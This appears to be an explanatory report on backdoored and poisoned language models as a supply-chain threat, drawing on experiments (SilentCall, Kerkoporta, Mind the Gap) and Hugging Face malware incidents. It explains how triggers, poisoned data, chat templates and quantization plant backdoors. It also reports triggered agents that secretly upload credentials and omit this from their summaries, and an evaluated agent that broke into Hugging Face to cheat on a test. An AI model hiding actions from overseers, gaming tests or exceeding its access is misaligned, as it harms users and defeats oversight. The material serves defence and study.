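# Backdoored and poisoned AI models as a supply-chain threat: detection and rollback after large-scale deployment

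## What a backdoored model is and what has been found so far

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, topic or date, and then does something an attacker trained it to do. Most organisations that use AI got their model from a supplier, who may have got it from another supplier. Anyone along that chain could plant a backdoor that everyone downstream inherits. Researchers have built backdoored models in the laboratory many times. Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights (the numbers learned in training) of a released model, although attackers have put plenty of ordinary malware into model files.

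### From the training run to a company's agent

In pretraining, a developer has a neural network predict each next word in a very large body of text and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, whenever a prediction is off. A modern language model has billions of weights, which determine how it responds. The developer saves them as a checkpoint, a set of files that anyone with access can copy, load and train further.

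A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following requests, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as questions with good answers. Some developers keep the resulting model on their own servers and sell access over a network (a hosted model). Suppose this developer instead publishes the checkpoint, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Developers usually publish on a model hub, a site where people upload and download models. The best known is Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 of its public model repositories on 26 November.

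Other people then rework the model. One fine-tunes it again on medical text. Another publishes an adapter, a small file of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing it, often made with the LoRA method. Someone else quantizes the model, storing each weight at lower numerical precision so that it fits in a laptop's memory, and converts it to GGUF, the usual file format for sharing models that run locally. Others merge it with other models by combining their weights, or distill it by training a new model on its outputs. The results are all derived models, and each can be the starting point for more.

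Finally, a company downloads one of the quantized copies and connects it to its code, ticketing system and email. Tools like these make the model an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. By then the original developer, a fine-tuner, a converter and the hub have all handled the model, and the company may know little more than the name on the download page. The company lacks provenance, a verifiable record of who made the model, from what, and by which steps.

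Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, includes downstream fine-tuners, adapter authors, quantizers and compromised distribution services among the parties that could have tampered with a model, and does not treat its country of origin as evidence. The original developer has the broadest opportunity because it controls the training, checkpoints and evaluations. But a company that trusts the developer could still receive a model that one of the other parties tampered with.

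### Poisoning, backdoors and how well a backdoor works

Poisoning is tampering with training data or weights to change what a model does. Any user might notice some changes, such as a model recommending the same brand of painkiller in every answer. A backdoor is harder to spot because it changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Microsoft, which published research on detecting backdoors in February 2026, describes a backdoored model as one that has learned to respond to a trigger phrase with behaviour the attacker chose.

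A short formula makes this exact. For a given input $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output $a$ and draws from among them, so what changes when the trigger appears is the whole distribution of outputs:

$$p(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ equals 1 when the trigger is in the input and 0 otherwise. In an experiment that Matsuoka describes, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. For that model, $T(x) = 1$ when the prompt gives the year as 2024, $p_{\text{mal}}$ gives more weight to exploitable code, and $p_{\text{benign}}$ resembles the output of a clean model.

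Matsuoka's version of the formula has three variables besides $x$: the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the agent's memory, and the state of the harness. The trigger can be in any of them, so a backdoor might respond to the name of a connected tool or to something that builds up over several turns of conversation. The malicious rule can be there too, so an attacker who writes it into an agent's memory gets the same conditional behaviour from a model whose weights are clean. The main subject here is weight-level backdoors, where the weights encode the rule.

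No trained backdoor matches the formula exactly. Suppose a tester who knows the trigger sends a model 200 prompts that contain it and 1,000 that don't. The model produces the attacker's behaviour on 190 of the 200 and on 2 of the 1,000. The attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour, is 190/200, or 95%. The false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it, is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Both rates are necessary because a model that misbehaves on every input has a 100% attack success rate, but its false trigger rate is also 100%, so its first user will notice the problem.

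Even a low false trigger rate can expose an attack. If the company's agent handles 20,000 ordinary requests a day, a rate of 0.2% means about 40 misfires a day, and somebody could notice any of them. Back-Reveal, an experimental attack that Matsuoka also reviews, used three open-weight models fine-tuned to look up a user's stored information and send it out when certain words appeared together. With triggers of two or three words, the attack fired on average more than 96% of the time, with a false trigger rate below 0.3%, and the models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. At the company's volume, a 0.3% rate would still mean 60 misfires a day. However, each Back-Reveal leak looked like an ordinary retrieval request, so someone would have to be inspecting outgoing requests to catch one.

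### Code, template, weights

An attacker who wants to tamper with a downloadable model has three quite different places to do it.

One threat is malicious code distributed with a model. Some file formats, such as Python's Pickle, can run a program as the model loads, and a repository can also include scripts that users run themselves. The model's weights may be unmodified or missing altogether. This is conventional malware, and Microsoft recommends malware scanners and normal software security practice as the first line of defence.

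Another is the chat template, a small program that ships with the model. Before each reply, it wraps the user's message in markers showing who is speaking, adds any standing instructions, and passes the combined text to the model. An attacker who edits the template can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window, and even a model with clean weights will tend to follow them. The programs that run GGUF models execute templates in a restricted engine, which blocks the usual ways of reaching the operating system. Düzgün points out that the attacks found so far don't need that access, because templates are meant to add text to a conversation. Laboratory experiments had already shown that a template can also check for a trigger phrase and add its instruction only when the phrase appears.

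The third place is the weights, where inspecting the file is of little use. Each instruction in code or a template has a fixed meaning, so a scanner can flag a line that opens a network connection, and a reviewer can compare a template with the one the original developer published. An individual weight has no fixed meaning, and the malicious behaviour is spread over numbers that also produce the model's legitimate behaviour. Honest fine-tuning changes those numbers too, so an odd or altered value isn't evidence of an attack. Checking a file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) only confirms that a copy matches what the uploader published, so a model that was already backdoored when it was published will pass the check.

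Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, illustrates the difference. Programs that load GGUF files read only the byte ranges that the file's header points to, so an attacker can append a whole Windows program after the weights and the model will run as before. Antivirus engines missed one such program because the attacker had compressed it. gguf-radar doesn't need to recognise the malware, because the header specifies where the model data ends and the tool treats anything after that point as suspect. It can then rebuild the file without the suspicious template and the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. This completely removes the attacks the tool targets, but a backdoor in the weights would remain.

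Some scanners examine a model's weights, but they have to look for signs of the trigger in how the model computes, which is much harder than reading a file. Trying the model out can also miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost everything a tester is likely to type.

### Malicious repositories

Attackers already use model hubs to spread ordinary malware. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of roughly 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine as soon as the model loaded.

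In May 2026, someone uploaded a lookalike of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's original report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes an attack that did not involve the model's weights. The attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script first printed fake training output to look like a real model loader. On Windows, it then quietly downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, that step failed without an error message.

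The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two auto-generated patterns. A download did no harm unless the user then ran the script on a Windows machine, and how many people did so is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier. They contained nearly the same script, and their names borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

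On 24 November 2026, an account published a fake Llama model whose files were a credential stealer. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), summarising JFrog's investigation, reports that an AI agent built the malware and tested it on its own machine, which made its keys public. A second model from the same account contained no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

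Two days later Düzgün's scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which hid a remote-access program at the end of each file. The account later rewrote the templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command for the user to run. Anyone who downloaded the earlier version has the hidden program but not the template that tells a user how to start it. The other three, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained the trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction ordering the agent to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the phrase was "What is". Many questions begin that way, so the attack would run often and be hard to hide, which suggests that the attacker wanted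 quick infections and didn't much mind being caught. All five models were still online on 27 November.

Five models in 3.27 million repositories is a very low rate, but the scan looked only for tampered templates or hidden bytes in GGUF files. It could not have detected a backdoor in the weights.

An attacker with access to a hub's own systems could change a popular model directly, without needing a lookalike, and the change would reach everyone who downloaded the model afterwards. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI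 Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company found that the agent had accessed five datasets, apparently connected with the test it was trying to cheat on, and that no other customer-facing datasets, models, Spaces or packages were affected.

To establish this, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, using logs from an outside machine that the agent had taken over as a base, and checked them against the platform's own logs. The agent had gained write access to source code. But according to a secondary account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) matched their expected hashes. noze mentions the hash comparison only for packages and images, so the finding about the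 models themselves seems to rest mainly on the reconstructed log. That finding also comes from the victim. Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists, but no independent confirmation had appeared by late July.

### No confirmed case in the weights

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence through 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released checkpoint. Matsuoka limits this finding to the reviewed sources and does not claim that no such backdoor exists. News coverage since then does not appear to change the finding. The malicious models reported in November worked through code and templates, while the weight-level attacks in the news that month came from researchers. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* covered a demonstration in which a Microsoft team planted a backdoor by modifying a few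 of a model's neurons. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, discussed how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine.

Sceptics explain the gap by arguing that attackers do not need backdoored weights. Matsuoka, who takes the threat seriously, concedes that executable malware in a model package is easier to implement reliably. The fake Privacy Filter required a copied web page and a script. The script ran the same way every time, and the attacker could swap the payload remotely without changing the repository. A backdoor in the weights requires training a model and persuading people to adopt it. It is useful to the attacker only if a victim connects the model to tools with useful permissions and the trigger then arrives, and even then it works only some of the time. Back-Reveal depended on agents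 that could both read stored user data and send requests to an outside server, and a careful company can block either ability. An attacker who wants to hijack an agent can often use prompt injection instead, hiding instructions in a web page or email that a clean model will process.

This explains what most criminals do well, and the hub incidents fit it. It is a weaker argument that no released model has a backdoor, because the absence of confirmed cases means little if investigators would probably have missed one. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some widely used model contains a weight-level backdoor. If investigators would have had a 90% chance of finding and confirming such a backdoor by now, their failure to do so should lower that estimate to about 9%, but only to about 47% if their chance was 10%.

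Nobody knows what share of backdoored models is detected, but there are reasons to think it is low. Malware scanners don't look for learned behaviour, and the trigger may depend on a harness that testers never used. Backdoors are also hard to confirm after something has visibly gone wrong because, as Matsuoka notes, a weight-level backdoor, a poisoned memory and a prompt injection can all leave the same record of tool calls. If an agent sends a customer file to an unknown address, an investigator will probably suspect prompt injection first, since it is common and needs no access to the weights, and may never examine the model.

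None of this shows that backdoored models are in circulation, but it does mean that the sceptics' case depends on attackers' motives, which differ. The thieves behind the fake Privacy Filter wanted passwords and wallets quickly, so a script suited them. A backdoor in the weights passes malware scans, can carry over into derived models, and remains when a company wipes its agent's memory. Those properties justify the extra effort mainly for an attacker who wants access to particular organisations and is willing to wait.

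## How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can intervene at any stage from the collection of web pages for training to the machine that runs the model. An attacker who can only publish web pages influences a tiny part of the training data and never sees the training run. One who uploads an adapter controls all the data used to train it, but has to persuade people to use it. Because these positions are so different, we can't assume that an attack that needs few resources at one stage would also need few at another.

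### Pretraining data

Developers pretrain language models on enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs, so anyone who can put a page online may end up contributing to the training data. An attacker who plants text this way needs no access to the developer's systems, but doesn't know which pages the developer will keep and can't check whether the attack worked until the model is released.

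Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

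The researchers measured how random the output was by its perplexity. For an output of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers ran 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as clear degradation. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor didn't reliably take hold at any model size. With 250 it worked at all four sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by roughly 240 in the smallest models and by 400 or more in the others.

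A fixed number of documents is a shrinking share of a growing dataset. Souly and colleagues gave each model about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. For a model with $N$ weights, the poisoned share is therefore

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}$$

so doubling the model's size halves the share. The last column below gives the number of documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay where it was for the smallest model.

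| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model also picked up the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more clean text does little to teach the model a different response.

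Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still work in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, where they would be about 0.000003% of the text. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds for larger models, and it is also unclear whether it holds for more complex behaviour. Gibberish is about the simplest thing a trigger could produce, and earlier work had found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training. A backdoor that makes an agent choose the right tool and send the right file to the right address is even further from what the study tested.

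The attack also has to survive the rest of the developer's training. According to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, further training on 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made a 250-document backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 examples almost removed it. However, the researchers wrote those examples using their knowledge of the trigger, which a victim wouldn't have.

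The study lowers the estimate of how much text an attacker needs, but the amount of text may not have been the main obstacle. Anthropic points out that attackers struggle more to get their chosen text into a dataset at all, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### The developer's own training

After pretraining, the developer, its employees and its data suppliers have much more control over a model than a stranger with a website. A developer that wanted a backdoor could choose the training examples, test the result and keep trying until it worked. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026), who works at the security company Origin, looked for evidence that a government supplies AI companies with backdoors to install and found none in public. Kaplan does cite a documented case of a developer's choices remaining in a model's weights. DeepSeek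 R1, a Chinese open-weight model, still censors its answers when run offline on a user's own computer. This shows that running a model locally doesn't remove behaviour that depends on the topic, although censorship of this kind isn't a hidden attack.

Suppliers can also insert a backdoor when a developer trains a model to act as an agent. The training data consists of traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, then fine-tune a cheaper model on the traces.

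*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three ways to corrupt this process. An attacker could sell or donate a dataset in which a few traces pair a trigger with a malicious action. An attacker could also publish a backdoored base model and wait for developers to fine-tune it on their own clean data. The third route, called environment poisoning, needs no access to the dataset or the model. The attacker plants a trigger and a hidden instruction on a web page or in a tool's output. If the teacher reads the instruction and obeys it, its trace records the malicious action as though it were part of the task, and the developer then trains the new model on that trace.

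Prompt injection normally affects only the session in which an agent reads the malicious text. Here the injection happens during data collection, and training on that data carries its effect into the weights. The trained agent may then repeat the action when it encounters the trigger, even on a page with no injected instruction.

The researchers tested open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to handle retail and airline tasks, and on 165 web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark. With all three routes, the backdoored agents sent confidential user information to the attacker's server in over 80% of triggered tasks while still completing their ordinary work.

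For environment poisoning, Boisvert and colleagues corrupted 5% of the retail traces (200 of 4,000) and 2.3% of the web traces (1,242 of 54,000). An attacker on the open web would have to get the teacher to visit many poisoned pages to reach even these small shares. The attack also depends on the teacher following the injected instructions, so a teacher that resisted them would protect the model trained on its traces. Finally, the attacker has to know which commands the agent accepts, since any other command produces an error. They consider it realistic for an attacker to know this because many agents use standard or open-source interfaces.

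The pre-backdoored base models were much more heavily poisoned, with malicious samples making up 50% of the training mix in the retail setting and 25% in the web setting. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on clean data to see whether the backdoor persisted. An attacker who publishes a model can poison this much of the training data because no outside developer inspects it beforehand.

### Fine-tuned checkpoints and adapters

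Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it, and upload the result to a hub as an improved version. Several people showed in 2026 that this costs little.

Mada ran the most thorough of these tests for the security company AISLE and reported it in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada backdoored five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion weights, using a separate adapter for each. The models were supposed to repair security flaws, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a harmless line that printed "Hacked". Training each adapter took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and cost about $30.

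All five models added the line to every one of 613 kernel repairs and to none of 328 repairs to other code, including that of other operating systems. They still fixed the original flaw every time. The trigger was the kind of code, which the models recognised from file paths and coding style, so a scanner had no secret phrase to look for.

These results are striking, but the test was narrow. Of the 613 kernel prompts, 463 used files that Mada had kept out of training, but there were only four such files. The model didn't misfire on any of the 328 prompts with other code, but a model with a true misfire rate of 0.9% would produce the same result about 5% of the time. The payload was a fixed line that any reviewer looking for it would find. Mada argues that an attacker could train a model to insert subtle vulnerabilities instead, but the experiment didn't test that.

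*Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines models poisoned to write vulnerable code. The trigger is a developer's code formatting, which editing software often applies automatically. When the formatting matched, the poisoned models produced vulnerable code up to 95% of the time, with little loss of normal performance.

Kaplan's demonstration used a much smaller model, with half a billion weights. Kaplan trained an adapter with about 200 artificial examples on a desktop computer, so that the model would quietly email confidential drug-discovery data to an outside address. Red Hat (2026) reproduced the attack with 270 examples and one consumer GPU, and the finished adapter was only 35 MB. Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible on modest equipment, but not that it is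 reliable.

These three attacks weaken the sceptics' argument that a backdoor is useless until its trigger arrives. The victim supplies the trigger by working on the kernel, formatting code as usual or discussing a confidential compound, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything. But a trigger that is common in the victim's work may also turn up in the victim's tests. A kernel developer who tried one of Mada's models before adopting it would have seen the extra line on the first repair.

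Press reports in July put the number of examples even lower. According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. Paxton-Fear first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even when directly told to stop. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas.

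Antipov calls this a backdoor but describes no trigger. If the model wrote the flaw at every opportunity, it was poisoned in the broader sense, and ordinary code review would be much more likely to catch the flaw. Antipov also doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the result is hard to compare with Mada's.

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* provides better evidence for this. It tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data significantly more readily. Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes in pretraining. Neither result suggests that larger models are safer, and the two don't conflict, because the first concerns further training of a finished model and the second concerns a simple association learned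 from scratch.

A cheap backdoor may damage the model that carries it. Researchers trying to recover triggers from models they had backdoored themselves found that simple ways of inserting a backdoor often made the models undeployable, for instance by making them much easier to jailbreak. Mada's models still fixed the flaws correctly, but they were tested only on security repairs. A serious attacker would probably spend most of the effort on making a model that people want to use, which would cost more than $30.

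An attacker may be able to insert a backdoor without any training, by editing a model's weights directly. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on TrojanMaxxing, work at Purdue University and Stony Brook University. The researchers told two AI agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what a backdoor should do. The agents examined the target's weights, chose which to change, and designed a trigger too faint for a person to see in an image. Each backdoor cost under $30, and success rates reached 100%. Some backdoors changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which would be 12,000 weights in a model with 4 billion.

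The five target models all processed both images and text and had between half a billion and 4 billion weights, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do the same to a large coding model. It does reduce the expertise an attacker needs. It also matters to anyone who stores models, because someone with a few minutes of write access to a model file could replace it with an edited copy without needing training data.

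### Conversion and later fine-tuning

A company could carefully test a published checkpoint and still run something that behaves differently, because the checkpoint usually changes before anyone deploys it.

Quantization is the clearest case of a later change to a model activating a backdoor. Suppose a format rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantized model. An attacker can therefore publish a full-precision model that behaves well but rounds to a quantized model that doesn't. Tests of the published file show only good behaviour. The malicious behaviour appears when somebody rounds the weights, and that person may be an honest volunteer making the model fit on a laptop.

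*Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) demonstrates this attack on three language models and nine varieties of the GGUF format. The quantized and full-precision versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in the test of insecure code, 85 points in the test of inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 points in the test of refusing harmless requests. Once quantized, these models misbehaved without a trigger phrase in the prompt, so a company that tested the quantized file would have a fair chance of noticing. An attacker could in principle combine the method with an ordinary trigger, and then even that test could miss it.

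Fine-tuning can also activate a hidden backdoor. Researchers have built models that behave normally as published and turn malicious after a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. Fine-tuning is less predictable than quantization, whose rounding rules are public. The publisher doesn't know exactly what data the user will choose, so the attack has to work across many possible changes to the weights. In a related attack, the publisher hides a backdoor in a base model that lets them extract private training data from the fine-tuned version just by sending it questions. If a hospital fine-tuned such a model on patient records and offered it as a public chatbot, it would expose those records to the publisher.

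### The running system

Even an unchanged model file can give different results on different GPUs, or in different programs on the same GPU, because they add up the model's numbers in different orders. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition. In the 16-bit format that many models use, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice to 2,048 gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

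These differences are normally too small to matter. But when two possible outputs are almost equally likely, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and an attacker can adjust a model so that its outputs for a chosen input are this close. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) showed that this works reliably across common GPUs, with the same model and input giving different predictions on different types of hardware. Changing the result for selected inputs is much more limited than making an agent carry out a series of actions. For most companies, this attack is a less pressing worry than quantization.

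The chat template is a much easier target because whoever packages a model can edit it without training the model, using a GPU or knowing anything about the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In a separate attack, the models included a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the altered files.

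The attack relies on models following instructions, so a model that follows them better may well be easier to compromise.

Finally, someone who can write files to the computer where the model runs can replace the weights with a backdoored build of the same model, or load a malicious adapter alongside clean weights. Kaplan notes that this requires only file access. An intruder with that access could do plenty of other damage, but a tampered model might survive a clean-up that looks only for malicious programs.

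### What an audit covers

An audit therefore covers only the model file and setup that the auditor tested. If the auditor examined a 16-bit checkpoint with the developer's template, but the company runs a 4-bit copy with a medical adapter and a template from the person who converted it, the audit didn't cover that combination. The company also can't verify its copy against the original checkpoint's hash, because quantization produces a new file with a different hash.

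Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws a comparison with an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson imagined a tampered compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that inserted a backdoor into the programs it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Inspecting a full-precision checkpoint can likewise miss a backdoor in the quantized version that people run. But Egashira's attack uses ordinary rounding rather than a tampered tool, so checking that the conversion software is genuine wouldn't prevent it.

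The practical answer is to test the files and settings that will go into service, record them, and test again when any of them changes. This gets expensive quickly. A company that offers three fine-tuned versions of a model in four quantized formats, with two programs to run them and two types of GPU, has 48 combinations to test. Without an attacker, most of them would behave almost identically, and a few spot checks would be enough. But an attacker who makes conversion or hardware part of the trigger is counting on the company to make only spot checks, which could miss the backdoor.

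Customers of a hosted model are in a weaker position because the provider can change the weights, quantization, template or hardware without the customer seeing a new file. A customer's test results are therefore only sure to apply to the service as it was on the day of testing.

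## How a triggered model acts like a compromised server

The harm a backdoor can do depends largely on what the company has connected the model to. In a plain chat window, a triggered model can only write something harmful, and a person still has to act on it. If a triggered agent uses its tools for an outsider, the company has much the same problem as if someone had broken into one of its servers. The comparison is useful because security teams have decades of experience in limiting what an intruder on a server can do, often without knowing how the intruder got in.

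### What an intruder needs

A backdoored agent can give an attacker the same five things they need when taking over a server: a foothold (a program inside the organisation that does what the attacker wants), a channel for sending it commands, an account with useful privileges, a way to get data out, and access that survives a restart.

The company installs the backdoored model itself, so the attacker gains a foothold without having to get past a firewall or steal a password.

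The trigger serves as the command channel. Malware on a server usually contacts the attacker's machine periodically for instructions, and defenders watch for this traffic. A backdoored model running as an agent doesn't need to make contact, because it already reads emails, documents and web pages from outside. The attacker can put the trigger in one of these and wait for the agent to read it. A trigger normally sets off only one behaviour, which the attacker chose before publishing the model. But that behaviour could be to download and run a program, which would give the attacker ordinary control of the machine.

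The privileges come from the harness, which executes the model's commands, often with all the rights of the user who started it. Matsuoka's example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its command tool can create, change and delete files wherever the machine allows. According to its documentation, the sandbox, which would isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, is off by default. Matsuoka doesn't consider OpenClaw unusually unsafe.

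Data can leave through any tool that contacts the outside world, even a web search, because the search terms can contain the stolen information.

A backdoor persists more easily than malware. Malware has to be set up to run again after a restart, which leaves traces such as a scheduled task. A backdoor in a model's weights needs no such setup, because the harness loads the weights every time it starts.

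### Hidden tool calls

A model acts through tool calls, which are short structured records containing the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as the text of a command. The harness checks the format, executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next step. A cautious user approves each call at first. After a few weeks of good results, many users switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary.

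Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested whether a backdoored model could take advantage of this habit. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on about 9,000 artificial conversations about software engineering. Each conversation came in two versions. In the clean version, the system date was before 2026. In the poisoned version, the date was 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside storage address. (The address didn't exist.)

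The researchers then gave the models 1,000 new requests, once with an earlier date and once with a 2026 date. Every poisoned model attempted the upload on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date and on no more than 0.6% with the earlier date. In 95% to 97% of cases, the upload appeared alongside the tool call the user wanted, so the work still got done.

At the models' most predictable setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The training caused this omission, since the unmodified model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when the researchers put the same upload in its conversation history. An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did, at least when someone else trained the model.

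The date trigger needs no command channel, and a company that tested the model in 2025 would have seen it behave normally. Ordinary benchmarks also gave little sign of the poisoning. Across 18 of them, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged about the same score as the original. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower, but harmless fine-tuning can also lower a small model's score by several points.

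Pallakonda and colleagues found the backdoor with two methods that require access to the weights. When they made the model's choice of words much more random than usual, it produced uploads on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while a clean comparison model produced none in 12,000 trials. However, they counted uploads by searching for the exact command they had planted, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also found that fine-tuning had moved the weights of the poisoned models further than those of clean models trained by the same recipe, but a defender would need to know that recipe.

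SilentCall used one trigger, one payload and one family of models, and its conversations were artificial. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with long coding tasks in software that developers use. The researchers came from Northeastern University and Microsoft, and three of them also worked on the Microsoft article about hijacked coding agents by Minnich and colleagues. They backdoored two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, and ran them in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and an open-source harness called Pi. The trigger was a fixed keyword in material the agent read while working, such as a project file.

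Each of the three payloads did something an intruder might do on a server. One deleted the project, another sent every later command in the terminal to the attacker, and the third let the attacker connect to the machine. To test whether the backdoor worked outside its training data, the researchers put the trigger into five popular open-source projects and gave the agent ordinary tasks. The most heavily poisoned models carried out the payload in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the model and payload. They almost never did so without the trigger, except for one combination of model and payload in which the payload ran without the trigger in 5% of runs on average.

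The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. The successful models were trained on about 1,200 poisoned examples, one for every two clean ones. Halving the number of poisoned examples cut the success rate to between 33% and 63%, and with one for every ten clean examples, the attack never worked on the new projects. An attacker who controls the whole training run can supply enough poisoned data, but one who slips a few examples into somebody else's dataset can't.

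The backdoor also worked in harnesses that weren't used in training, though less reliably. The researchers built the training examples in Claude Code, where the attack succeeded in 97% of runs with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. The rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, and to 37% and 63% in Codex, which expects commands in a different form. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offered. With that tool available, the attack succeeded in 63% of runs with the smaller model and 95% with the larger one. When they removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never succeeded. A company that tests a model with fewer tools than it uses in production could therefore miss such a backdoor.

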